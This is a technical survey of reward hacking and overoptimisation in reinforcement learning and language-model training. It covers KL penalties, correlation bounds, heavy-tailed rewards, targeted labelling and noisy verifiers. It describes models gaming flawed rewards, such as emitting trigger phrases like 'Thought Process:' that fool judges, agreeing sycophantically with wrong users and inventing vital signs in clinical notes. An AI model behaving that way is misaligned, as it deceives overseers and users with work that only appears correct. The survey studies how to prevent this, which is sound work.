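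### Discounting uncertain rewards during training

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies a similar idea while the agent is learning. The method trains five value estimates and simulates three human annotators who score the rewards. With the paper's settings, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

(average estimated value)/(1 + disagreement among the estimates + disagreement among the annotators).

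In a 10 by 10 grid with three traps that give a misleading reward of 4, an agent using a standard learning algorithm visited traps 4,289.5 times on average in the last 100 episodes of training. The agent with discounted values visited them 274 times, 93.6 per cent fewer.

This is weak evidence that the method can find errors nobody knew about. One of the simulated annotators has a noise level of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the disagreement marks the traps by construction. In a separate comparison, using only the disagreement among value estimates still reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, while the full method reduced them to about 0. But avoiding traps didn't mean completing the task. In the main comparison, the average true return rose from −19.8 for the baseline to −4.0, which is what an agent would get by wandering until the 40-step limit with a penalty of 0.1 per step.

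Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Another table gives 10 trap visits instead of 274 for the same method, grid size and number of episodes. The paper also reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, although its averages for the two, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

The formula can also favor uncertain actions when estimated values are negative, because dividing by a larger number lowers a positive value but moves a negative one closer to zero. Suppose one action has an estimated value of −3 with no disagreement and another has −4 with a total disagreement of 1. Their scores are −3 and −2, so the agent picks the second, even though its estimated value is lower and less certain. Subtracting the disagreement instead would give −3 and −5, and the agent would pick the first.

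## Does staying close to a reference policy restore the guarantee?

A pessimistic agent needs an estimate of how wrong the surrogate might be at each action. Developers of language models usually take a simpler approach, starting from a model that already writes reasonable text, called the *reference policy*, and training it to raise the surrogate reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference. If the surrogate is accurate on the reference policy's outputs, it should also be accurate on most outputs of a policy that stays close to the reference.

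### The regularised objective

The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over outputs x drawn from π, and it is 0 only when the two policies are identical. A model that writes one response to a prompt makes a single choice, so reward counts once and there is no discounting. Training then maximises

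J(π) = E_π[R̂(x)] − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π_R̂(x) = π₀(x) · exp(βR̂(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for R̂(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = (1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · KL(π‖π_R̂).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π_R̂.

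Surrogate 3 illustrates the effect of increasing β. It is correct for a and b but gives c a reward of 1.1 instead of 0. In this example, the reference policy matches the earlier data for Surrogate 3, with 50 per cent a, 49.9 per cent b and 0.1 per cent c.

| β | Probability of c | Average true reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.978 | 0.03 |
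| 20 | 0.011 | 0.976 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.215 | 0.782 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 6.66 |

At first the policy mainly shifts from b to a, which helps. Later it shifts to c, and the true reward collapses.

"Near-optimal" can now mean either that the policy is close to π_R, the best policy for the true reward with the same penalty, or that it earns more true reward than the reference policy. Neither guarantees a return close to the best possible. If the reference policy never produces the best response, no reweighted version of it will. Even with the true reward in place of Surrogate 3, the policy at β = 10 would earn 0.981 instead of 1.

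The closeness argument still holds under the first meaning. The penalty is the same under both rewards, so it cancels. If the rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, the loss in the regularised objective is therefore at most 2ε for any β. For Surrogate 3, this bound is 2.2, and the actual loss at β = 100 is 1.04.

A small average error guarantees much less. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup et al., 2026), which studies how to steer a generative model with several surrogates at once, shows that for small β, the KL divergence between the policies for the true and surrogate rewards is about β²/2 times the variance of the surrogate's error under the reference policy. This implies a regularised regret of about β/2 times that variance. For Surrogate 3 the variance is 0.0012, so the formula would give a regret of 0.06 at β = 100, far below the actual 1.04. The formula works only while the trained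 policy's outputs still resemble the reference policy's.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models and called it *overoptimisation*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. Overoptimisation can occur with both methods.

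For reinforcement learning, the gold score relative to the starting model follows

d · (A − B · ln d), where d = √KL,

and A and B depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. With A = 1 and B = 0.5, for example, the score peaks at a KL of 7.4 and is back where it started at a KL of 55.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements of which response was better in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain.

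Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy chooses without regard to reward. Two limits apply to the gain in true reward:

- With a KL divergence of at most K, the gain is at most σ√(2K). Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(βR) raises its mean by βσ² and costs a KL of β²σ²/2, and eliminating β gives this formula.
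- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, the policy can at best choose the best of about 2pM responses it knows something about. This limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A KL budget much larger than ln(pM) is therefore pointless. With 300,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at a KL of about 13, even if p = 1. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37 per cent.

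This theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limits, the proxy equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so further optimisation never makes the policy worse on average. Real reward models don't equal this expectation.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold-standard model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured the highest average gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached for any N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, a curve in ln M for 99.0 per cent, and a curve in √M for 80.3 per cent. These data hardly distinguish the two logarithmic forms, but tests on the larger proxies favoured √(ln M). Finding the peak also required the gold reward, so a designer with only the proxy wouldn't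 know at which N to stop.

### A guarantee from correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the reference policy. They assume only that the surrogate and true rewards are correlated over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits, and the rewards can differ by any amount on pairs it rarely visits.

The bound also covers tasks with many steps. Let μ_π(s, a) be the share of a policy's discounted visits that go to each state-action pair, and μ₀(s, a) the same share for the reference policy. Standardise each reward by subtracting its average under μ₀ and dividing by its standard deviation there. Call the results Z for the true reward and Ẑ for the surrogate. Their correlation r, which must be positive, is the average of Z · Ẑ under μ₀. The distance from the reference policy is the *chi-squared divergence*,

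χ² = Σ (μ_π(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a).

The proof has three steps:

1. Under μ₀, the difference Ẑ − rZ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².
2. Its average under μ_π is therefore Σ (μ_π − μ₀) · (Ẑ − rZ), which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most √((1 − r²)χ²).
3. That average is also the surrogate gain minus r times the true gain, with each gain measured in standard deviations.

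Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (surrogate gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a surrogate gain of 1, the square root is 0.6 and the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With a surrogate gain of 0.6, the bound guarantees only that the policy is no worse than the reference.

In the example with Surrogate 3, the correlation under the reference policy is 0.50. At β = 10 the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.0025, and it actually rises by 0.0038. At β = 20 the guaranteed rise is 0.0018 and the actual rise is 0.0020. At β = 50 the bound allows a fall of 0.33, and the actual fall is 0.19.

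Maximising the surrogate return minus a multiple of √χ² maximises this lower bound. The multiple is the surrogate's standard deviation under the reference policy times √(1 − r²), so the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. The bound is 0 for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the bound can't do worse than the reference, but it may be far from optimal. If the reference policy is within ε standard deviations of the best return, the new policy is within ε minus its guaranteed gain.

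Sometimes the guaranteed gain is 0 even though an improvement is easy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples for every correlation between 0 and 1. For r = 0.5, a one-step task starts in state 1 two thirds of the time, where the reference policy picks between two actions at random, and otherwise in state 2, where there is nothing to choose. These three outcomes are equally likely:

| Outcome | True reward | Surrogate reward |
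|---|---|---|
| State 1, first action | 1 | 1 |
| State 1, second action | −1 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | −1 |

Always taking the first action raises both rewards, and the true reward rises by 0.82 standard deviations. But the surrogate gain is only 0.41 and the square root is 0.71, so the bound allows a loss of 0.60. Taking the first action only slightly more often than the reference policy does shrinks both numbers in proportion, so the bound is never above 0.

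### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the surrogate. For a surrogate gain g, in standard deviations, it is

true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 1, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the surrogate gain is at most √χ², so 1 is the largest surrogate gain possible at this distance. A policy achieves it only by multiplying the reference policy's share of visits to each pair by 1 + Ẑ. Its true gain is then the average of Z · (1 + Ẑ) under the reference policy, which equals r.

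Both bounds are positive exactly when g is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²). The newer bound guarantees larger improvements, but it doesn't certify any policy that the older one couldn't. The condition has the same form as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, which compares the surrogate gain per unit of distance with the sine of the angle between the two rewards. Here r, the correlation, is the cosine of that angle.

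### Experiments with penalties on visits

The penalty in the correlation bound uses χ² divergence, whereas developers usually apply a KL penalty to language models. It also compares the states and actions that the policies visit, instead of the action probabilities in each state as the usual penalty does. This second difference disappears for a model that writes a single response, but it matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy giving slightly less insulin than the reference can drive glucose far outside the healthy range.

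They tested both differences in five tasks with flawed surrogates. In the traffic task, for example, the surrogate is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. An agent trained without a penalty makes its cars block motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic moves fast while everyone else waits. In the glucose task, the surrogate gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The table gives the median true return over five runs.

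| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not reported |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

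Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy. Penalising differences in visits instead of actions made a large difference in the glucose and tomato tasks. The choice between χ² and KL mattered less. For the language model, the 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, and in the pandemic task the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on visited states. The improvement from a penalty can be limited, however. In the pandemic task, training on the true reward did far better than any penalised method.

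For each method, these figures use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way.

Liu and colleagues trained agents on their worst-case objective in the same five tasks. These agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the older penalty, and their true returns were competitive. Part of the improvement came from better estimates of how unusual each state-action pair is. The original method trained the network that makes these estimates too little, so its agents still visited pairs that the reference policy never did.

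The worst-case results depend on r, the correlation between the surrogate and true rewards, which nobody knows without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A value chosen this way may not match the actual correlation, and if the actual correlation is lower, the guarantee no longer holds.

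### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty gives no comparable guarantee when the surrogate's scores have *heavy tails*. This means that the probability of a score above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Extreme scores are then rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to keep the policy from favoring them.

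Suppose a policy imitates the reference except that it produces scores above t with probability 10/t. Since those scores are all above t, they contribute at least 10 to the average score. When t is large, the KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) · ln((10/t) / (original probability of a score above t)).

For an exponential tail, the original probability is e^(−t) and the logarithm is close to t, so the KL stays near 10 as t grows. For a heavy tail such as 1/t³, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the KL approaches 0.

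| t | New probability of a score above t | KL, exponential tail | KL, 1/t³ tail | χ², 1/t³ tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

In the last row, the policy with the 1/t³ tail behaves like the reference policy 99,999 times out of 100,000, yet its average surrogate reward is about 15 higher. Replacing 10 with a larger number makes this gain as large as we like, and the KL divergence, along with the penalty, still shrinks to 0 as t grows. If the true reward has a light tail, a divergence this small can hardly raise its average above the reference policy's.

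χ² behaves differently from KL, as the last column shows, because it depends on the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, while KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a KL of 13.8 and a χ² of 999,999. The surrogate gain is at most √χ² times the surrogate's standard deviation under the reference policy, so if that standard deviation is finite, a policy with a very small χ² can't have a large surrogate gain. If it is infinite, the correlation r isn't defined and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound doesn't apply.

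Kwa and colleagues show that these bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think an agent trained with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to raise both the surrogate reward and the KL, which might also raise the true reward. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a target value, because the agent can then raise its surrogate reward by making rare extreme outputs more extreme while the quality of its other outputs falls.

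Light tails help most when the surrogate's error X is independent of the true reward V. The surrogate reward is V + X, so the regularised optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(β(V + X)) = exp(βV) · exp(βX). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, and the policy improves V exactly as if there were no error. When V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β increases. This calculation requires the average of exp(βX) to be finite for every β, so it doesn't cover exponential tails, although they count as light.

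Without independence, light tails aren't enough. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The error averages 0 at every value of V. But almost all extremely high surrogate scores come from large errors, so selecting for those scores almost always gives outputs with V no higher than 1.

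Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger one's scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of 13.35. So these reward models appear to have light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

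Overoptimisation would not occur if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward, perhaps because responses that exploit a reward model's mistakes also have features people dislike. They acknowledge other explanations, including heavier tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

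Capping the surrogate reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. If a designer caps the profits and losses that a share-trading agent is trained on, training penalizes a ruinous loss no more than a large one that also exceeds the cap.

### Choosing which outputs to label

A designer who can get some true labels can correct the surrogate before training on it. Labelling a sample of the reference model's outputs will usually miss the ones that cause trouble. In the example with Surrogate 3, a sample of 100 would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including action c. *How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes labelling outputs from a different distribution, called the *envelope*.

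Let R̂ now be the corrected surrogate, and let ρ be the distribution from which the designer draws outputs to label. The paper proves that

regularised regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(R̂ − R).

The variance measures how much error remains on outputs like the labelled ones. The coverage factor C is the largest coverage ratio, with ρ as the data distribution, of any policy we would get by training on a mixture of the two rewards, (1 − t)R̂ + tR for t between 0 and 1.

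We can derive the bound by following the path from t = 0 to t = 1. The regret equals β times the integral over the path of (1 − t) times the variance of R̂ − R under the policy at t. Since 1 − t integrates to 1/2, the regret is at most β/2 times the largest variance on the path. Measuring that variance under ρ instead adds at most a factor of C. For small β and ρ = π₀, C is close to 1, which agrees with the approximation for weak penalties.

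The designer can't compute this path because it depends on the unknown true reward. The paper therefore assumes that the true reward and the corrected surrogate both lie within a known distance of the current surrogate. It then finds the highest probability each output could have after training on any such reward. Dividing these probabilities by their total gives the envelope, which has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor.

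The result depends only on the model trained on the current surrogate. If that model gives an output probability s, the output's unnormalised envelope probability is

s / (s + (1 − s) · exp(−βσ)),

where σ is the largest amount by which the assumption lets the reward for that output alone rise. Suppose there are two outputs with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and βσ is 5 for both. The formula gives 0.999 and 0.943, so 51 per cent of the labels go to the first output and 49 per cent to the second. To draw from the envelope, the designer can sample from the surrogate-trained model and reject common outputs more often than rare ones. This means training a model on the flawed surrogate first, and the paper concedes that designers typically can't verify the assumption about distance.

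A simple example shows how many labels this can save. There is one good output with a true reward of 0 and K bad outputs with a true reward of −1. The reference model produces a bad output with probability ε, split equally among the K. The surrogate gives 0 to the good output and a positive reward to each bad one, and each label corrects the surrogate's reward only for the labeled output.

With K = 100 and ε = 0.01, each bad output appears about once in 10,000 samples from the reference model. The paper proves that labelling up to about 7,100 of these samples still fails with probability at least 95 per cent. When it fails, at least about 12 bad outputs keep their inflated rewards, and enough optimisation makes the model produce them almost all the time. About 1,540 labels from the envelope are enough to correct every bad output with probability at least 95 per cent. No fixed sampling distribution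 can avoid the failure with about 71 or fewer labels, so the envelope may use many more than necessary. Its advantage also depends on each label giving the surrogate no information about other outputs. If a few examples were enough to learn what all the bad outputs have in common, far fewer labels would be needed.

The paper's first experiment does allow such generalisation. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model scored how complete the notes were. This surrogate reward overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the reference score in place of physicians. For each method, another model rewrote the scoring instructions using eight labelled notes, and the note-writing model then trained on the revised scores.

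| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models' reference scores differ by 0.095 (95 per cent interval 0.049 to 0.150). But the envelope model scored only 0.007 higher than the untrained one, so the main benefit was avoiding harm. Another language model supplied the reference scores, so physicians might rank the notes differently.

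The second experiment concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and it could choose only between that answer and the correct one. Optimising the model for a judge that rewarded agreement raised its error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. The error rate was still above 33 per cent after 256 labels on ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1 per cent after 256 labels on answers from the envelope. Drawing every possible answer took about 450 samples from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference model. However, there were only 116 possible answers, so a designer could have listed them all and labelled each one once.

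## What do noisy labels and human comparisons guarantee?

Correcting a surrogate with new labels works only if the labels are right. Automatic checkers can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) illustrates. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3, and a language model judge may accept a wrong answer because it opens with "Let's solve it step by step". People make mistakes too, and they often only compare two outputs instead of scoring them. The harm from these mistakes depends mostly on whether they favour some actions over others.

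### Labels flipped at fixed rates

Suppose the true reward R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A checker accepts a wrong answer with probability e₀ (a false positive) and rejects a right one with probability e₁ (a false negative). The expected label is then e₀ for a wrong answer and 1 − e₁ for a right one, or in one formula

E[R̂ | R] = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) · R.

Statisticians call λ = 1 − e₀ − e₁ Youden's index. If λ is positive, the expected label is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, so for a single choice the ranking of policies stays the same. If λ is 0, every policy gets the same expected label. If λ is negative, the ranking reverses.

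With e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.3, λ is 0.5, and the expected label is 0.2 for a wrong answer and 0.7 for a right one. A method that is right 90 per cent of the time has an expected label of 0.65, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has 0.5. The better method still scores higher, but the gap is 0.15 instead of 0.3. A policy with surrogate regret δ therefore has true regret 2δ, and telling the two methods apart equally reliably takes about six times as many labels as it would without errors.

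The constant e₀ can do harm in a task that can end early. In the earlier example, the agent waits forever to keep collecting a constant reward instead of stepping to a goal. False positives there make waiting worth 2 and the goal only 0.7, even though λ is positive.

### When some answers fool the checker

The formula requires the error rates to be the same for every action. Suppose a third method is right only 10 per cent of the time, but the checker accepts 90 per cent of its wrong answers because they are written convincingly. Its expected label is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.88, higher than the 0.65 for the method that is right 90 per cent of the time. The agent switches to the third method, and the agent's success rate falls from 90 to 10 per cent. If only one in a thousand answers in the test data came from this method, the measured false-positive rate would still be about 0.2.

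Small differences in error rates cause only a limited loss. If every action's expected label is within η of the formula's value, the bound for scaled rewards limits the loss on a single choice to 2η/λ. With λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.2 when η = 0.05. For the convincing style, η is 0.63 and the bound is 2.52, which guarantees nothing because the loss on a single choice cannot exceed 1.

### Noisy checkers in language-model training

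Developers now train many language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer or runs each piece of code. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes e₀ and leaves a signal proportional to λ.

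Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how the share p of wrong answers to a prompt changes during this training. With learning rate η, they derive

dp/dt = −η · λ · p²(1 − p)² / σ(p),

where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the labels. If λ is positive, p falls to 0, and if λ is negative, p rises to 1. At λ = 0 there is no systematic change. A model that never produces a right answer (p = 1) stays there whatever λ is, because it has no right answers to reinforce.

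Noise can slow training by much more than the factor λ. With a perfect checker, the labels become more uniform as the model improves, and dividing by their shrinking standard deviation amplifies the signal from the few remaining mistakes. False negatives keep the standard deviation from shrinking, so in the long run the fraction of wrong answers, p, falls as 1/t instead of 1/t². For e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.3, going from 50 per cent wrong answers to 1 per cent takes about 5 times as many updates as with a perfect checker, and going to 0.01 per cent takes about 46 times as many.

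To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code and added artificial errors to the labels. Accuracy on new problems rose when λ was positive and fell when it was negative. But a real training run ends before the limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that the language model's final accuracy was 20.8 per cent with clean labels. At λ = 0.3, it was 16.0 per cent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 per cent when most were false positives, a difference that λ alone doesn't explain.

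A KL penalty also makes noise affect the final result. The regularised optimum multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(βR̂), so noise that shrinks the reward by a factor λ has the same effect as multiplying β by λ, and the optimum stays closer to the reference policy. Suppose the reference model is right 20 per cent of the time and β is 5. With clean labels the optimum is right 97 per cent of the time, but with λ = 0.5 it is right only 75 per cent of the time.

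A designer who knows the error rates can undo this effect by replacing each label with (R̂ − e₀)/λ. In the example, an accepted answer then gets 1.6 and a rejected one −0.4, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* derives this "backward" correction and a "forward" one that reweights the terms of the training update. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward version needs only the false-negative rate, which the designer can estimate by having a second checker review about 10 per cent of rejections. Either correction must come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. Neither correction addresses errors that depend on the answer, and the forward one failed on wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

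### What the experiments found

Some language models can tolerate a great deal of random noise in their rewards. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi cover, reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, so λ was only 0.2. Their 7-billion-parameter model still scored 72.0 per cent on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, even though λ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

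Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such damage, because it brought too little reward. In these experiments, the drop in accuracy depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the model already used it before training.

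The same thing happens with real checkers. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge that could be fooled by generic openings, and 94 per cent of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". The judge's average error rate before training would not have predicted this. Another checker's false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as it checked answers from stronger models. At 0.83, λ is positive only if the false-negative rate is below 0.17. This rise was measured outside reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi found no direct measurement of how often models trigger such errors as training proceeds.

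One widely discussed result appears to contradict the theory. Random rewards, for which λ is 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of them when given the first 60 per cent of each. Others attribute the gain to the training algorithm, which may amplify behaviours the model already has. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. It affects the rest of the evidence because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

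### When any reward may be corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what an agent can guarantee when reward errors can depend on the state in any way. They define a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, which adds a corruption function to an ordinary Markov decision process. In each state, this function maps the true reward to the reward the agent observes. The agent's goal is to maximize the true reward, which it never observes directly.

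The no-free-lunch theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" shows that without further assumptions, no agent can do much better than the worst one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any true reward and any corruption function are possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each true reward R with 1 − R. Some corruption function produces the same observations in both cases, so the agent behaves the same way. Let D be the difference between the best and worst returns under R. If the agent's regret under R is x, its return is x below the best and D − x above the worst. The worst policy under R is the best under 1 − R, so the agent's regret under 1 − R is D − x. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

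In the one-state example, actions a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, and the mirror image gives them 0, 0.05 and 1. An agent that always takes action a loses nothing under the original rewards and 10 under the mirror image. An agent that chooses between a and c with equal probability at each step loses 5 under either, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough for an agent that maximises observed reward. A single state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 can attract the agent and keep it there forever. But such a limit does help an agent that chooses less aggressively. Suppose that at most q of N states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common: at least a tenth of the states have a true reward of at least 0.9, at least half have at least 0.5, and so on.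 Everitt and colleagues' *quantilising* agent explores first, then picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least 1 − √(q/N), and stays there. Its average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

When one of 100 states is corrupt, the agent picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.9. There are about ten or more of these, and at most a tenth of them are corrupt, so the expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the loss is at most 0.19. This guarantee would not hold if only one state had a high reward.

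Under a different assumption, the agent's average regret falls to 0 in the long run. Suppose the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by asking a supervisor. If at most q states give corrupt information and at least 2q + 1 states provide information about each state, the majority is always right, so the agent can learn the true reward. This fails if the sources share the same mistake, because then more than q of them are corrupt.

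### What comparisons reveal

People often find it easier to compare two outputs than to score one. Most methods for learning from comparisons use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers x to y is

1/(1 + exp(−(R(x) − R(y)))).

In the one-state example, this means people prefer a to b 51.2 per cent of the time and a to c 73.1 per cent of the time. Taking the logarithm of the odds recovers the reward difference, which for a and c is ln(0.731/0.269) = 1.

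The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Unlimited comparisons that link all the responses therefore determine the reward up to one constant per prompt. The policy determines the response but not the prompt, so these constants don't affect which response is best. Every policy that is optimal for the learned reward is therefore optimal for the true reward, so inclusion of optimal policies holds.

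Inconsistency in people's answers is useful because it can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. If everyone preferred a to b and b to c every time, the comparisons would reveal only the order of the options, not the size of the differences. The order is enough to choose between a, b and c, but not between b and a gamble on a or c.

### When comparisons are limited

With finite data, the learned reward is close to the true one only where the comparisons provide enough information. After n comparisons of a and b, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 2/√n. The true difference is 0.05, so reducing the standard error to half of that takes 6,400 comparisons. Large differences are even harder to measure. If x is better than y by 5, people prefer it 99.3 per cent of the time, and measuring the difference with the same standard error takes about 38 times as many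 comparisons, although only a few are needed to see that x is better.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study what a fixed set of comparisons can guarantee when the reward is a linear function of known features. They prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward that makes the observed answers most probable, converges to the true reward in the directions that the data compare. But a policy optimal for this estimate can still fall short of the best policy by a fixed amount, however many comparisons there are. If the agent instead uses a pessimistic estimate, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the best policy well enough.

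A variant of the one-state example shows how the maximum-likelihood estimate can fail. Suppose the data contain a million comparisons of a and b but only one of b and c. With probability 0.28, c wins that comparison by chance. The estimate then puts c's reward at the top of the allowed range, and an agent that always takes c loses its entire return of 10. A pessimistic agent has a very low lower estimate for c, so it chooses between a and b and loses at most 0.5. Because comparisons measure only differences in reward, this lower estimate must be relative to a baseline response, and the guarantee depends on which baseline the designer chooses.

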